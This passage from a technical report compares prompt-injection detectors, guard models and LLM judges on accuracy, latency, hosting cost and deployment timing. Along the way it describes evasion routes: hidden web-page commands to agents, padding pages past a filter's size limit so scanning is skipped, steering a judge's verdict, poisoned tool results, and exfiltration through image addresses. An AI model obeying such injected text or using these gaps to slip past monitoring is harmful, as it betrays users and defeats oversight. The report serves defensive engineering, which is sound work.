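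The verdict comes last so that the critique can change it, and the application has to wait for nearly the whole form. The times below are for these reasoned verdicts; a one-word answer from the same models would be faster. The numbers of prompts are calculated from the published precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall.

| Detector | Type | Seconds | Attacks caught (of 159) | Benign prompts flagged (of 770) | F1 |
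|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Encoder | 0.04 | 25 | 37 | 0.23 |
| Protect AI v2 | Encoder | 0.04 | 63 | 133 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Guard model | 1.00 | 86 | 74 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard model | 0.53 | 117 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Judge | 1.52 | 138 | 30 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | 2.02 | 146 | 37 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | Judge | 2.67 | 132 | 15 | 0.86 |
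| GPT-5.1 | Judge | 4.04 | 125 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge | 5.88 | 142 | 28 | 0.86 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheapest judge here, caught more than twice as many attacks as Protect AI's encoder with less than a quarter of the false alarms, and GovTech chose it for production. GPT-5.1 takes another 2.5 seconds and raises F1 by only 0.03. It flagged 27 fewer benign prompts than Flash-Lite but missed 13 more attacks, a tradeoff that the F1 scores don't show. If these rates held, a service with 100,000 benign messages a day would see about 3,900 false alarms with Flash-Lite and about 400 with GPT-5.1. That reduction could justify the wait for a busy chatbot that blocks whatever it flags, but GPT-5.1 was the worse choice for an application that mainly needs to catch attacks.

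F1 was lower in every case when Le and colleagues turned on the models' own thinking mode. They allowed Gemini and Claude models 1,024 tokens of hidden reasoning and set the GPT models to low effort. The judge already has to reason in writing to fill in the form, so a second round of reasoning may have added little.

The instructions mattered more. With the same models, the form outperformed the jailbreak prompt in OpenAI's open-source Guardrails library, which has the model give a verdict and a confidence score straight away. Adding an explanation field to OpenAI's prompt didn't close the gap. But the two prompts also define attacks differently, and GovTech wrote the test as well as its own prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning first.

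Le and colleagues gained little by combining judges. Averaging the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.90 in a cross-validated test. A third judge sometimes helped slightly, and every combination of four did worse than its best three. Judges that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest, but the operator pays for all of them. The team recommends the pair for labelling data offline.

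The comparison with encoders is imperfect because the delays come from different hardware, and gpt-oss-safeguard ran on Groq, a host known for fast inference. These differences can't explain the gap between 0.04 and 1.52 seconds, but they may explain smaller gaps in the table.

The test also covers more than prompt injection. The judge's instructions define an attack as an attempt to evade safety rules or obtain harmful content, and many of the 159 attacks are requests of that kind. One is a question about how a community can mobilise against government policies, with no instruction to override anything. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, so it would probably let such a prompt through. Other attacks do resemble indirect injection, such as a web page that hides a command to an agent in a comment. Le and colleagues don't report results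 for the two kinds separately, so their study shows that judges are much better at GovTech's whole task, but not how much better they are at detecting injections.

The result for Amazon's hosted filter looks like a mistake. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 benign prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. If someone swapped its two labels, the filter caught 100 attacks and raised 3 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.76 at 0.63 seconds.

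Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to all the judges in the table. Newer small models may be faster or more accurate, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between types of detector than of how fast or accurate judges are now.

### Guard models as a middle option

Fine-tuning lets a guard model work with shorter instructions and a shorter answer than a general judge. On GovTech's test, gpt-oss-safeguard took about a third as long as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and raised half as many false alarms, though it missed 21 more attacks. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to apply any written policy the operator supplies. Other guard models, such as Llama Guard, come with fixed categories of harm, which may not include prompt injection.

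Guard models can be much faster than this with short answers and a local GPU. *Inference Latency on Multi-turn Adversarial Defense Latency Benchmark (inference)*, a page on Wizwand, which collects published results, lists 43 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4, 64 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 125 for Granite Guardian 3.3. It lists 4 milliseconds for two encoder classifiers. The page gives an Nvidia A100 as the hardware for every entry, including services that run on Microsoft's and Google's own machines, so its figures are only a rough guide. By those figures, guard models take ten to thirty times as long as an encoder and well under a tenth as long as GovTech's judge.

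Some guard models can also reason before answering, which brings their latency and price closer to a judge's. For this reason, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made with Nvidia, lists the reasoning and direct modes of several guard models separately. It covers harmful content in general, and the models tested include Nvidia's own. It also notes that one call can score both the user's message and the main model's answer. This avoids paying for two scans, but the verdict on the message arrives only after the main model has answered, too late to stop an agent that has already acted on the message.

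### BrowseSafe: a guard model for web pages

Zhang and colleagues built their guard model, BrowseSafe, for agents that operate a web browser. Perplexity, an AI search company, released it publicly. The team also built a benchmark of 14,719 web pages, about a quarter of them reserved for testing. They placed text from real websites in realistic page code and added harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and comments. They put injections into some pages, either in hidden code or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage so that the instruction fits the page's subject.

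Harmless look-alikes made detectors less accurate. Across more than 20 detector configurations, average balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of benign pages passed) fell from 90 percent on pages with no look-alikes to 81 percent on pages with three. Detectors were also better at finding injections in hidden code than injections rewritten into visible text. Khodayari and colleagues' web survey found most real injections in hidden code, so the benchmark may be harder than current traffic in this respect.

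BrowseSafe is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It therefore needs the memory of a large model but roughly the computation of a small one. The table compares BrowseSafe with other detectors on the test pages. The share of benign pages flagged is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Recall (%) | Benign pages flagged (%) | F1 | Median delay |
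|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 21 | about 0 | 0.35 | 0.19 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22 | about 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 s |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 78 | 4 | 0.85 | about 2 s |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79 | 6 | 0.86 | about 2 s |
| Sonnet 4.5, up to 32,000 reasoning tokens | 80 | 6 | 0.86 | 23–36 s |
| BrowseSafe | 84 | 2 | 0.90 | under 1 s |

The delay for Sonnet 4.5 is the range across its settings. The model refused to classify up to 669 of the 3,680 test pages, and the team counted each refusal as an alarm. Newer models have replaced both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

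Prompt Guard 2 ran on a CPU, where 0.19 seconds is about the time it takes to process one 512-token window, but the test pages can be as long as 80,000 tokens. If it processed only the start of each page, its low recall is partly due to text it never received. In that case, scanning every window would have taken longer and perhaps caught more.

Unlike GovTech's judges, some models improved a great deal when they could reason first. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 26 percent of benign pages. A budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens cut this to 6 percent, while recall fell from 86 to 80 percent. GPT-5 mini's false positive rate fell from 27 percent at the minimal reasoning setting to 4 percent at the low setting, with almost no change in recall. Larger budgets didn't improve either model further, and Haiku 4.5 didn't benefit from any amount of reasoning. A small reasoning budget therefore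 seems worth testing when a judge has no written steps to follow, but a large one mostly adds delay.

BrowseSafe's lead over the general models depends on how familiar the attacks are. For the main result, it trained on pages with the same kinds of attack, in the same kinds of places, as the test pages. When Zhang and colleagues trained versions without certain material and tested them on it, F1 changed as follows:

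| Material missing from training | F1 on that material |
|---|---|
| None (standard split) | 0.905 |
| Websites | 0.935 |
| Types of attack | 0.863 |
| Places in the page where attacks appear | 0.788 |

BrowseSafe performs about as well as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 on unfamiliar attack types, and worse than both on unfamiliar placements. Neither general model was trained on the benchmark. Outside testers have since got attacks past the released BrowseSafe model.

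To handle a long page quickly, BrowseSafe divides it into segments that don't overlap, classifies them in parallel and blocks the page if any segment looks malicious. Unlike an encoder, a generative detector has to process its instructions again with every segment:

input tokens = page tokens + segments × instruction tokens

A fine-tuned guard needs few instructions, so splitting the input into segments adds few tokens. A general judge has to reread its instructions for each segment. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, it would process 30,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to check a 20,000-token page in ten segments. Splitting also causes the same extra false alarms and blind spots as it does for encoders.

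A fine-tuned guard also gives the operator finer control over errors. BrowseSafe returns a score, and its developers could set the threshold by measuring false alarms. They found frontier models' outputs too poorly calibrated for this. GovTech's judge converts its verdict and confidence into one of six scores, so the operator has five possible thresholds.

### Checking an agent's action in several calls

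A judge can also check what an agent is about to do instead of what it has read. She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which intercepts each tool call that would change something, such as sending an email or paying money, and lets read-only calls through without a check. A language model then answers three questions in turn:

1. Does this tool help with the user's task?
2. Do its settings, such as the recipient and the amount, come from the request or from earlier results?
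3. Is this the only reasonable reading of the request?

A "no" to any question blocks the action. The system averages 3.6 language model calls per case to answer all three. She and colleagues compared it with one direct question to a judge and with one longer prompt covering the same three checks. Their test cases are short, with about two tool calls each. Accuracy is averaged over 11 models, and cost over four commercial ones at July 2026 prices.

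| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per case | Bad actions missed, vague requests | Bad actions missed, office tasks | Successful office tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 1,303 | 377 | $0.003 | 44% | 32% | 31% |
| One structured prompt | 1,657 | 1,212 | $0.006 | 15% | 21% | 37% |
| ProvenanceGuard | 3,979 | 1,761 | $0.011 | 2% | 19% | 13% |

The structured prompt doubled the cost and produced much of the improvement in catching bad actions. The separate calls nearly doubled the cost again, and on office tasks they mainly reduced unnecessary interruptions. At $0.011 each, a million checks cost $11,000, about a thousand times the earlier estimate for a million short scans with Protect AI's encoder.

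The time a check takes depends heavily on the model and how it is served. ProvenanceGuard took an average of 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, including network time, and 7.5 seconds with Qwen 3.5 9B on one local Nvidia 5090 GPU. Its questions must run in sequence because each depends on the previous answer, so adding machines wouldn't make an individual check faster.

Several calls to a small model can cost less than one call to a large one. ProvenanceGuard's three stages, run on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cost less than a single GPT-5 call. On vague requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 1 percent of bad actions, while GPT-5 missed 27 percent. On office tasks, ProvenanceGuard missed 17 percent and GPT-5 missed 2 percent, but GPT-5 also interrupted 45 percent of the successful tasks, compared with 13 percent for ProvenanceGuard.

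She and colleagues designed the system for honest mistakes, such as sending money to someone the user wanted to request it from, and didn't test it on injections. It might stop a hijacked agent that tries to pay someone when the user only asked for a summary. But any value from an earlier tool result passes the second question, including one an attacker planted. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, a false account number on a poisoned page would count as properly sourced.

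### Verdicts without writing, and attacks on the judge

Decision models, a new kind of product, skip the writing phase. A decision model takes a question and a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer, so there are no output tokens to wait or pay for. TypeSafe released the first well-known one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and about ten companies followed within weeks, according to *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026). *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's version, which is for classification, verification and routing work between agents.

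In the worked example, a decision model at the same input price would save only $1.50 per million scans compared with a judge that gives a one-word verdict. Compared with a judge that writes a rationale, it would save $300 per million scans and one second per scan. It also gives the operator a probability to set a threshold on, though this helps only if the probabilities match how often the model is right.

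Bennett tested eight decision models in October 2026 for Arize, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI applications. The tests covered false statements in answers, grading of model outputs, and tool choice by agents, but not injection detection. The leading models were close in accuracy and differed more in delay and price. Most of them changed their answers when Bennett worded the question badly. An operator who switches from a judge to a decision model would therefore have to test the question's wording as carefully as the model.

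Any detector that follows written instructions processes the attacker's text alongside the operator's instructions, so an attacker can try to influence its verdict as well as the main model. An ordinary encoder classifier doesn't have this weakness. Wu and Maslowski chose their local models partly for their ability to resist such attacks. Removing the written answer doesn't remove the risk, since Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026), in *Jev as a judge*, showed that an attacker can steer Jev's decisions too.

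## Running a detector at scale: hardware, queues and hosted prices

One scan by an encoder classifier costs a tiny fraction of a cent, but a busy service runs hundreds of scans a second. The operator either rents enough machines to handle the busiest minute of the day or pays a provider for each text it scans.

Suppose a service screens 100 texts a second, each 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words. With a 512-token window and no overlap, each text takes four scans, for a total of 400 scans a second.

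### Memory and the choice of hardware

A detector's parameters have to stay in memory for as long as it is in service:

memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The 184 million parameters of Protect AI's encoder take 0.74 gigabytes of memory at 4 bytes each. A guard model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and one with 12 billion takes 24. A generative model also stores intermediate results for every token it is processing. These take about 0.13 megabytes per token in a typical 8-billion-parameter model, so processing ten 3,000-token prompts at once takes another 4 gigabytes.

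*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the speed of its detector on three kinds of hardware. The detector combines an encoder with a small recurrent network that carries information between turns of a conversation, and it needs 2 gigabytes of memory. It took 474 milliseconds per turn on a free cloud CPU and 19 milliseconds on both an Nvidia T4, a small GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and an A100, a much more powerful GPU with 40 gigabytes. A single short text leaves most of a large GPU idle, so the extra power helps only when the GPU processes many texts at once.

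Guard models leave less choice of hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model would fill all of a T4's memory, so an operator would have to compress its parameters to 1 byte or less each, which can change some verdicts. On the A100, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 64 milliseconds. A CPU is probably too slow. If time grows in proportion to the arithmetic, such a model would need about 10 seconds just to process a text on the small cloud server where Protect AI's encoder took 104 milliseconds.

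### Batching

Processing texts in batches greatly raises throughput. Addagada's encoder took 18.4 milliseconds to process eight 256-token texts in a batch, 1.6 times as long as for one text, so throughput rose from 86 texts a second to 435.

Batching usually adds latency because messages must wait for a batch to fill. If short chat messages reach a GPU at 50 a second, the first message in a batch of eight waits about 140 milliseconds for the other seven, much longer than the scan takes. Operators therefore set a maximum wait, after which the server runs whatever has arrived. The wait matters less under heavy load, because messages collect anyway while the GPU is busy with the previous batch.

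Long texts avoid this wait because their pieces arrive together and can form their own batch. The four pieces of a 2,000-token text contain about as many tokens as Addagada's eight short texts, so the whole text should take roughly 18 milliseconds on the same hardware.

### Why delay rises near full load

Texts don't arrive at even intervals. Some arrive while the machine is busy and have to queue, and the queue grows steeply as the machine's spare time runs out. The simplest formula for one machine is:

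average time = scan time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time the machine is busy. If a scan takes 18.2 milliseconds, the average time including the wait in the queue is 52 milliseconds at 65 percent utilisation and 364 milliseconds at 95 percent. These figures assume random arrivals and widely varying scan times. When every scan takes the same time, as is nearly the case with full windows, the wait in the queue is half as long.

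When several machines share one queue, waits are much shorter than the formula suggests, because each text goes to whichever machine is free first. The formula also no longer applies once arrivals exceed capacity. If 12 GPUs can run 660 scans a second and traffic rises from 400 to 800, the queue grows by 140 scans every second. After one minute, a new text waits almost 13 seconds.

### How many machines the example needs

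The number of machines is:

machines = scans per second ÷ (scans per second per machine × target utilisation), rounded up

In Zizzo and colleagues' test, Protect AI's encoder ran 55 scans a second without batching. At that rate and 65 percent utilisation, handling 400 scans a second would take 12 GPUs, which would cost $24 an hour at the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

With a shared queue, 12 GPUs are more than enough to keep the average wait short. The standard queueing formula for several machines gives an average wait of under 1 millisecond with 12 GPUs, about 5 milliseconds with 9, and about 18 milliseconds with 8. Real waits would be somewhat longer because the scans arrive in groups of four. The extra GPUs are mainly there to handle bursts of traffic and machine failures.

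Batching reduces the number of machines needed far more than running each one closer to its limit does. If a GPU processes each text's four pieces together in 18.4 milliseconds, it can run 217 scans a second, and three GPUs at $6 an hour are enough. An operator would need to test this estimate, which combines measurements from different detectors and hardware, but it suggests that 12 GPUs is closer to what a badly configured service would need.

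CPUs can also compete on cost. AWS Marketplace's *Prompt Injection Detector v2* offers Protect AI's encoder on a CPU machine for a software fee of $0.10 an hour, plus Amazon's charge for the machine. The seller promises 20 to 40 milliseconds per scan. At 30 milliseconds and 65 percent utilisation, the example needs 19 such machines. At the 104 milliseconds that Protect AI measured on a smaller server, it needs 64. If Amazon charges $0.25 an hour per machine, 19 machines cost $6.65 an hour and 64 cost $22.40, including the software fee. Both estimates may be too low, because full windows take longer to scan than the short texts in Protect AI's test.

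### Hosted prices and billing units

Hosted detectors charge by the token or by the block of characters, and the unit can matter as much as the price.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails charges by the text unit, a block of up to 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for the content filters, which include prompt attack detection. The prompt attack filter alone costs $0.08 through a separate interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks. The $0.15 price dates from December 2024, when Amazon cut the price by 80 percent (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). Prices also differ by location. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the content filters cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*).

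Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page lists the service at $0.10 per million tokens after 2 million free tokens a month. The example service would use up the free tokens in ten seconds. Some security subscriptions include 3 billion tokens a month, which would last the example service about four hours.

Azure Prompt Shields bills by the text record, which also holds up to 1,000 characters. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* lists 5,000 free records a month. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs puts the standard rate at $0.38 per 1,000 records.

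A customer can also rent an open encoder by the token. Groq charges $0.03 per million tokens for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. Bedrock charges by the token for both general and guard models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small general model that could serve as a judge, costs $0.22 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, costs $0.07 for input and $0.20 for output.

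The table compares 50-token chat messages with the example's 2,000-token texts. It assumes four characters per token and 1,000 tokens of instructions for generative models. It excludes free allowances and discounts for repeated text.

| Detector | Million short messages | Million long texts | 100 long texts a second, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) on Groq | $1.50 | $60 | $21.60 |
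| Model Armor | $5 | $200 | $72 |
| Bedrock, prompt attack filter alone | $80 | $640 | $230 |
| Bedrock, all content filters | $150 | $1,200 | $432 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | $380 | $3,040 | $1,094 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), 200 output tokens | $114 | $250 | $90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one-word verdict | $232 | $661 | $238 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 200 output tokens | $495 | $924 | $333 |

If a hosted encoder cost $0.04 per million tokens instead of $0.03, the example would cost $28.80 an hour.

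Charging by the text unit makes short messages expensive. A 200-character message counts as a full 1,000-character unit, so the customer pays for five times as much text as the filter processes. Bedrock's prompt attack filter costs 16 times as much as Model Armor on short messages, but only about three times as much on long texts.

For long texts, a specialised filter can cost as much as a judge. Bedrock's prompt attack filter costs almost the same per hour as one-word verdicts from Luna, and Prompt Shields costs more than four times as much as either. A customer with this much traffic could probably negotiate a discount, but at list prices the reasons to use these filters on long texts are speed and convenience.

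### Limits on size and rate

Each service also restricts how much text a customer can send, and the example would exceed several of the default limits.

Google Cloud's Model Armor has a limit of 10,000 tokens per text for injection detection. If a longer text produces no match, the service returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". An application that blocks only on a match would let such a text through, so an attacker could pad a web page past the limit. Splitting long texts before sending them avoids the problem. Model Armor skips files over 4 megabytes altogether. Its default quota is 1,200 calls a minute, or 20 a second, which is a fifth of what the example needs, but customers can ask for more.

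Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation describes separate checks for user prompts and documents. Older preview notes, also titled *Prompt Shields*, give a limit of 10,000 characters for each and a rate of 1,000 calls per 10 seconds, the same rate as in the example. A 2,000-token text fits in one call, but many web pages are too long.

Gateways, which pass requests between an application and its model providers, can split longer texts automatically. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* splits them between words and counts the billable records in each piece. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the AISIX gateway checks the pieces in sequence, so the delay grows with the length of the text, and it has a timeout for each call but none for the whole text. At 77 milliseconds per call, a 50,000-character page would take almost 0.4 seconds.

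Rate limits are Bedrock's main constraint. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gave limits of 50 calls and 200 text units a second for the content filters, while the example needs 100 calls and 800 text units a second. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute, or 25 a second, for InvokeGuardrailChecks, and Amazon may reject a burst of calls even when the minute's total is within the limit.

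Amazon also offers two quality tiers, Classic and Standard, at the same price. Standard detects prompt attacks more reliably, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, but it can process text in another region, which may add network time.

### Measured delays of hosted services

Albrethsen and colleagues measured the three cloud services alongside local detectors and GPT-5 nano, which served as a judge. They all work for Highflame, which developed DeepContext, and two of them, Datta and Rajasekar, also built JavelinGuard. The accuracy test used 800 benign conversations and 210 in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. The share of benign conversations flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

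| Detector | Where it ran | Average per turn (ms) | Attacks caught (%) | Benign flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Local A100 | 4 | 60 | 5 |
| Protect AI's encoder | Local A100 | 4 | 61 | 10 |
| DeepContext | Local A100 | 19 | 83 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Local A100 | 43 | 42 | 6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Local A100 | 64 | 36 | 2 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Cloud | 77 | 11 | 2 |
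| Model Armor | Cloud | 81 | 54 | 8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | Local A100 | 125 | 57 | 3 |
| Bedrock's prompt attack filter | Cloud | 235 | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-5 nano | Cloud | 317 | 55 | 3 |

The cloud figures include some network time, unlike the local ones. Albrethsen and colleagues argue that this is fair because customers can't use the cloud services without a network. But delays might be much shorter for an application in the same region as the service. The figures are also averages, with no p99 and no test under heavy load.

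Granite Guardian's latency is uncertain because the paper gives 125 milliseconds in its results table but 1,430 milliseconds in its discussion. Wizwand lists the same timings as the table, so it does not independently confirm them.

The largest guard model was the fastest, so size doesn't explain the differences in speed. The number of output tokens probably matters more. GPT-5 nano took 317 milliseconds, far less than the 1.5 seconds or more taken by GovTech's judges, which fill in a long form before giving a verdict.

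The accuracy figures are little guide to performance on injections in web pages or tool results. In many of the test's attacks, no single message looks hostile, which favours a detector designed to track a conversation. Highflame also assembled the test, and DeepContext's training data included other samples from some of the same sources.

### Renting a machine or paying by the token

Renting becomes cheaper than a hosted detector above a certain amount of traffic:

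break-even texts per hour = hourly price of the machine ÷ hosted price per text

Screening a 2,000-token text with the hosted Prompt Guard 2 costs $0.00006, so a GPU rented at $2 an hour breaks even at about 33,000 texts an hour, or 9.3 a second. At 55 scans a second, four scans per text and 65 percent utilisation, the GPU can handle only 8.9 texts a second, so renting costs slightly more than the hosted service. With batching, it can handle about 35, and renting costs less than a third of the hosted price. At a hosted price of $0.04 per million tokens, the GPU breaks even at 6.9 texts a second, and renting is slightly cheaper even without batching.

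The same GPU breaks even with the cloud filters at much lower traffic: 2.8 texts a second for Model Armor, 0.9 for Bedrock's prompt attack filter and 0.2 for Prompt Shields. These comparisons assume that the operator would accept the rented encoder's accuracy in place of the service's.

An operator could also replace a hosted judge with a guard model on rented GPUs. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 48 trillion operations to process a 2,000-token text with 1,000 tokens of instructions. A GPU that does 200 trillion operations a second could process 4.2 such texts a second. At 65 percent utilisation, the example needs 37 of these GPUs, or $74 an hour at $2 each. Renting one GPU costs the same as buying one-word verdicts from Luna at 0.84 texts a second, a fifth of the GPU's capacity. It costs the same as using the hosted gpt-oss-safeguard at 2.2 texts a second, and at full scale renting saves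 only $16 an hour over that service across all 37 GPUs.

The hourly price of a GPU matters just as much. AWS will host a customer's own 8-billion-parameter Llama model for $0.114 a minute per copy, or $6.86 an hour. At this price, the break-even point with Luna rises to 2.9 texts a second, more than the 2.7 the assumed GPU can handle at 65 percent utilisation.

This arrangement suits services with long quiet periods, because AWS shuts the model down after five minutes without a call and stops charging. The next scan may wait tens of seconds for the model to restart, which is far too long for a user waiting for an answer. The default maximum of three copies per model would also be too low for the example.

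Quiet periods generally favour paying by the token. If the example's traffic peaks at 100 texts a second but averages 40, the hosted Prompt Guard 2 averages $8.64 an hour. Twelve rented GPUs still cost $24 an hour unless the operator shuts some down at night, while three GPUs with batching cost $6.

### A tutoring service with three defences

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares the cost and accuracy of three defences for a programming tutor. The attackers are students who try to make the tutor give them complete solutions. Maiorano tested each defence on 369 synthetic attacks and 111 synthetic benign questions in English and Portuguese.

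The cheapest defence is a layered set of rules that combines 30 text patterns, structural checks and markers around the student's code. The second is the larger Prompt Guard 2. The third is Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which here sent each query to GPT-4.1 to classify.

| Defence | Average delay (ms) | Attacks missed (%) | Benign questions flagged (%) | Queries per second | API charge per 1,000 queries |
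|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered rules | 2.5 | 46 | 0 | 400 | $0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 74 | 38 | 4 | 13 | $0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 1,471 | 0 | 16 | under 1 | $12.50 |

Maiorano favours the rules, mainly because they flagged no benign questions. But Prompt Guard and NeMo also flagged none with different settings. With those settings, Prompt Guard missed 41 percent of attacks, fewer than the rules did, and NeMo missed 2 percent but added about 200 milliseconds. The rules missed 73 percent of the Portuguese attacks, compared with 25 percent of the English ones, because they had fewer Portuguese patterns.

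The value of the stronger detection is less clear. When Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that the rules had missed to a tutor based on GPT-4.1, the provider's filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found no leaked solutions, though it may have missed subtle ones. On this test, an operator who paid $12.50 per thousand queries for NeMo would have gained little over the rules.

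The queries-per-second figures are one second divided by the average delay, so they describe a system that handles one query at a time. This doesn't really limit NeMo, because the work happens on the provider's machines. An application could reach 100 queries a second by keeping about 147 in progress at once, if its quota allowed it, but this would cost $4,500 an hour.

The zero charges for the two local defences exclude hardware. On a fully utilised machine that costs $2 an hour, Prompt Guard would cost about $0.04 per thousand queries at the speed Maiorano reports, and the rules would cost about $0.001. At 10 percent utilisation, Prompt Guard would cost about $0.41 per thousand, still only a thirtieth of NeMo's cost.

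## Blocking, parallel and after-the-fact scanning

An operator can hide much of a detector's delay by changing when the application waits for the verdict. The application can wait for the verdict before it calls the main model, run the detector and the model at the same time, or continue without waiting and read the verdict when it arrives. This choice doesn't change the detector's accuracy or the price of a scan.

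### Three timelines for one message

Suppose an LLM judge takes 1.5 seconds to check a user's message. The main model produces its first words after 0.5 seconds and finishes its answer after 2 seconds.

| Seconds | Synchronous | Parallel | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judge starts | Judge and model start | Judge and model start |
| 0.5 | | First words ready, but held back | User sees first words |
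| 1.5 | Verdict arrives, model starts | Verdict arrives, user sees first words | Verdict arrives |
| 2.0 | User sees first words | Answer complete | Answer complete |
| 3.5 | Answer complete | | |

The time to a complete answer is:

synchronous = scan time + model time = 3.5 seconds

parallel = the longer of scan time and model time = 2 seconds

asynchronous = model time = 2 seconds

Parallel scanning adds nothing to the time for the complete answer, because the judge finishes before the model does. It does delay the first words by a second. A chat application that shows its answer as the model writes should therefore compare the scan with the wait for the first word:

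added latency = scan time − model's time to first word, or zero if the model takes longer

By this measure, a judge that takes 1.5 seconds exceeds the 450-millisecond limit in MLCommons' chat test even when it runs in parallel. An encoder classifier that takes 40 milliseconds adds no delay when run in parallel, since the model in AMD's log typically takes 187 milliseconds to produce its first token.

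Average latencies make parallel scanning look faster than it is. Suppose the judge takes 1.2 seconds on nine requests in ten and 4 seconds on the tenth, for an average of about 1.5 seconds. If the model always takes 2 seconds, nine requests in ten have no added delay and the tenth takes an extra 2 seconds. The formulas also apply only when the detector and the model run on separate hardware, because on a shared GPU each slows the other down.

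### The price of starting early

When the detector flags a message, the application throws away an answer that it has already started paying for:

wasted cost per message = share of messages flagged × cost of a model call

NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives the example of a service where 2 percent of requests are unsafe. At an assumed price of $0.01 per model call, the wasted calls cost $200 per million messages. In return, the other 980,000 messages each get an answer 1.5 seconds sooner. The flagged share also includes false alarms.

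NeMo Guardrails handles the race between detector and model as follows:

1. It starts the check of the user's message and the main model together.
2. If the verdict comes first and the message is unsafe, it cancels the model call and returns a refusal. If the message is safe, it waits for the model.
3. If the model finishes first, it holds the answer until the verdict arrives.
4. It runs any checks on the answer itself, then returns it.

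In the example, the model has been writing for a second when the verdict arrives, so cancelling saves only the work of generating the last third of the answer. The check in step 4 needs the finished answer, so it can't overlap with the model, and its time still adds to the total.

NVIDIA labels the feature experimental. It works only when the application returns the whole answer at once, and requests for a streamed answer fall back to synchronous scanning. It therefore can't shorten the wait for the first word in a typical chat window.

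In parallel scanning, the main model processes the attacker's text before the scan has identified it as an attack. This is harmless as long as the model can only write text and the application withholds that text until the scan finishes. It becomes dangerous if the model can also use tools.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes how checks work in the JavaScript version of the company's Agents SDK. By default, a check on the user's message starts alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when the check fails. If the judge takes 1.5 seconds and the model requests its first tool after 1 second, the tool could start half a second before the verdict. This default is faster than true parallel scanning, which holds tool calls until the verdict arrives, but it protects less. Developers can switch to a blocking mode, in which the check finishes before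 the model starts.

These checks also cover only the user's input to the first agent in a workflow, so they would miss an injection on a web page. To catch one, a developer can attach a check to a tool and run it before or after every call. A check after the call can replace a poisoned result with a rejection message, which lets the agent continue without the result. But tool checks cover only tools that the developer defines as functions. They don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools that run shell commands, edit files and operate a computer, which are some of the most useful to an attacker.

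A later guide, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. It also advises putting a check next to the tool that has the side effect instead of relying on checks at the start and end of the workflow.

### Answers that have already reached the user

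A scan that finishes late can stop the rest of a response, but it can't recall text that the user has already received. This may be tolerable for a rude or false sentence, but an injection can make the model reveal private data in its first line. Some chat windows also load images automatically, and each request sends the image's address, including any data the model wrote into it, to the server's owner.

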